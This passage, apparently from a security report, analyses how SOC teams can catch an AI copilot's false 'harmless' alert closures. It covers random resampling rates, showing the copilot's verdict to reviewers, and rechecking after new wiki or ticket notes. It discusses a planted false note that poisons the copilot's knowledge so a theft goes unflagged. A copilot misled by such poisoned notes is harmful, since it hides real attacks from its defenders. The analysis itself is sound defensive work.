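Sampling acts on the catch rate. A senior analyst takes a random share *q* of closed alerts and investigates them again. If she recognises a false closure with probability *d*, the chance that she catches at least one of *n* false closures is:

$$1 - (1 - qd)^n$$

Bono's results give two rough values for *d*. Analysts who could see the wrong "harmless" verdict were right 54% of the time, and those working alone were right 83% of the time.

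| Share rechecked | Nights of theft | Reviewer sees the verdict | Reviewer doesn't see it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3 | 8% | 12% |
| 5% | 30 | 56% | 72% |
| 20% | 3 | 29% | 42% |
| 20% | 30 | 97% | over 99% |

Hiding the copilot's verdict from the reviewer helps and is easy to do, though the reviewer then has to start from the beginning. Reviewing a small sample catches long thefts fairly well and short ones badly. The detection rates are probably too high for a planted note, because they assume that each review is an independent chance to spot the problem. If the reviewer consults the same wiki as the copilot, she may be wrong every time.

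Random sampling also takes a lot of analyst time in a large SOC. In Illinois, rechecking 5% of the alerts left after automatic blocking would give a team of nine about 700 investigations a day.

A copilot allows a kind of sampling that takes less work. If its software logs which notes the model received, the team can recheck the first alert closed after the model receives a new or edited note, and ask somebody outside the SOC whether the note is true. The work then grows with the number of notes rather than the number of alerts. In the backup example, a phone call the next morning would end the theft after one night. The team has to repeat the check after every edit, and it will miss false claims that the copilot picks up from tickets unless it treats tickets as notes too.

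Analysts leave no such log, but the team can still check each new note when somebody writes it by requiring two-person approval and a phone call.
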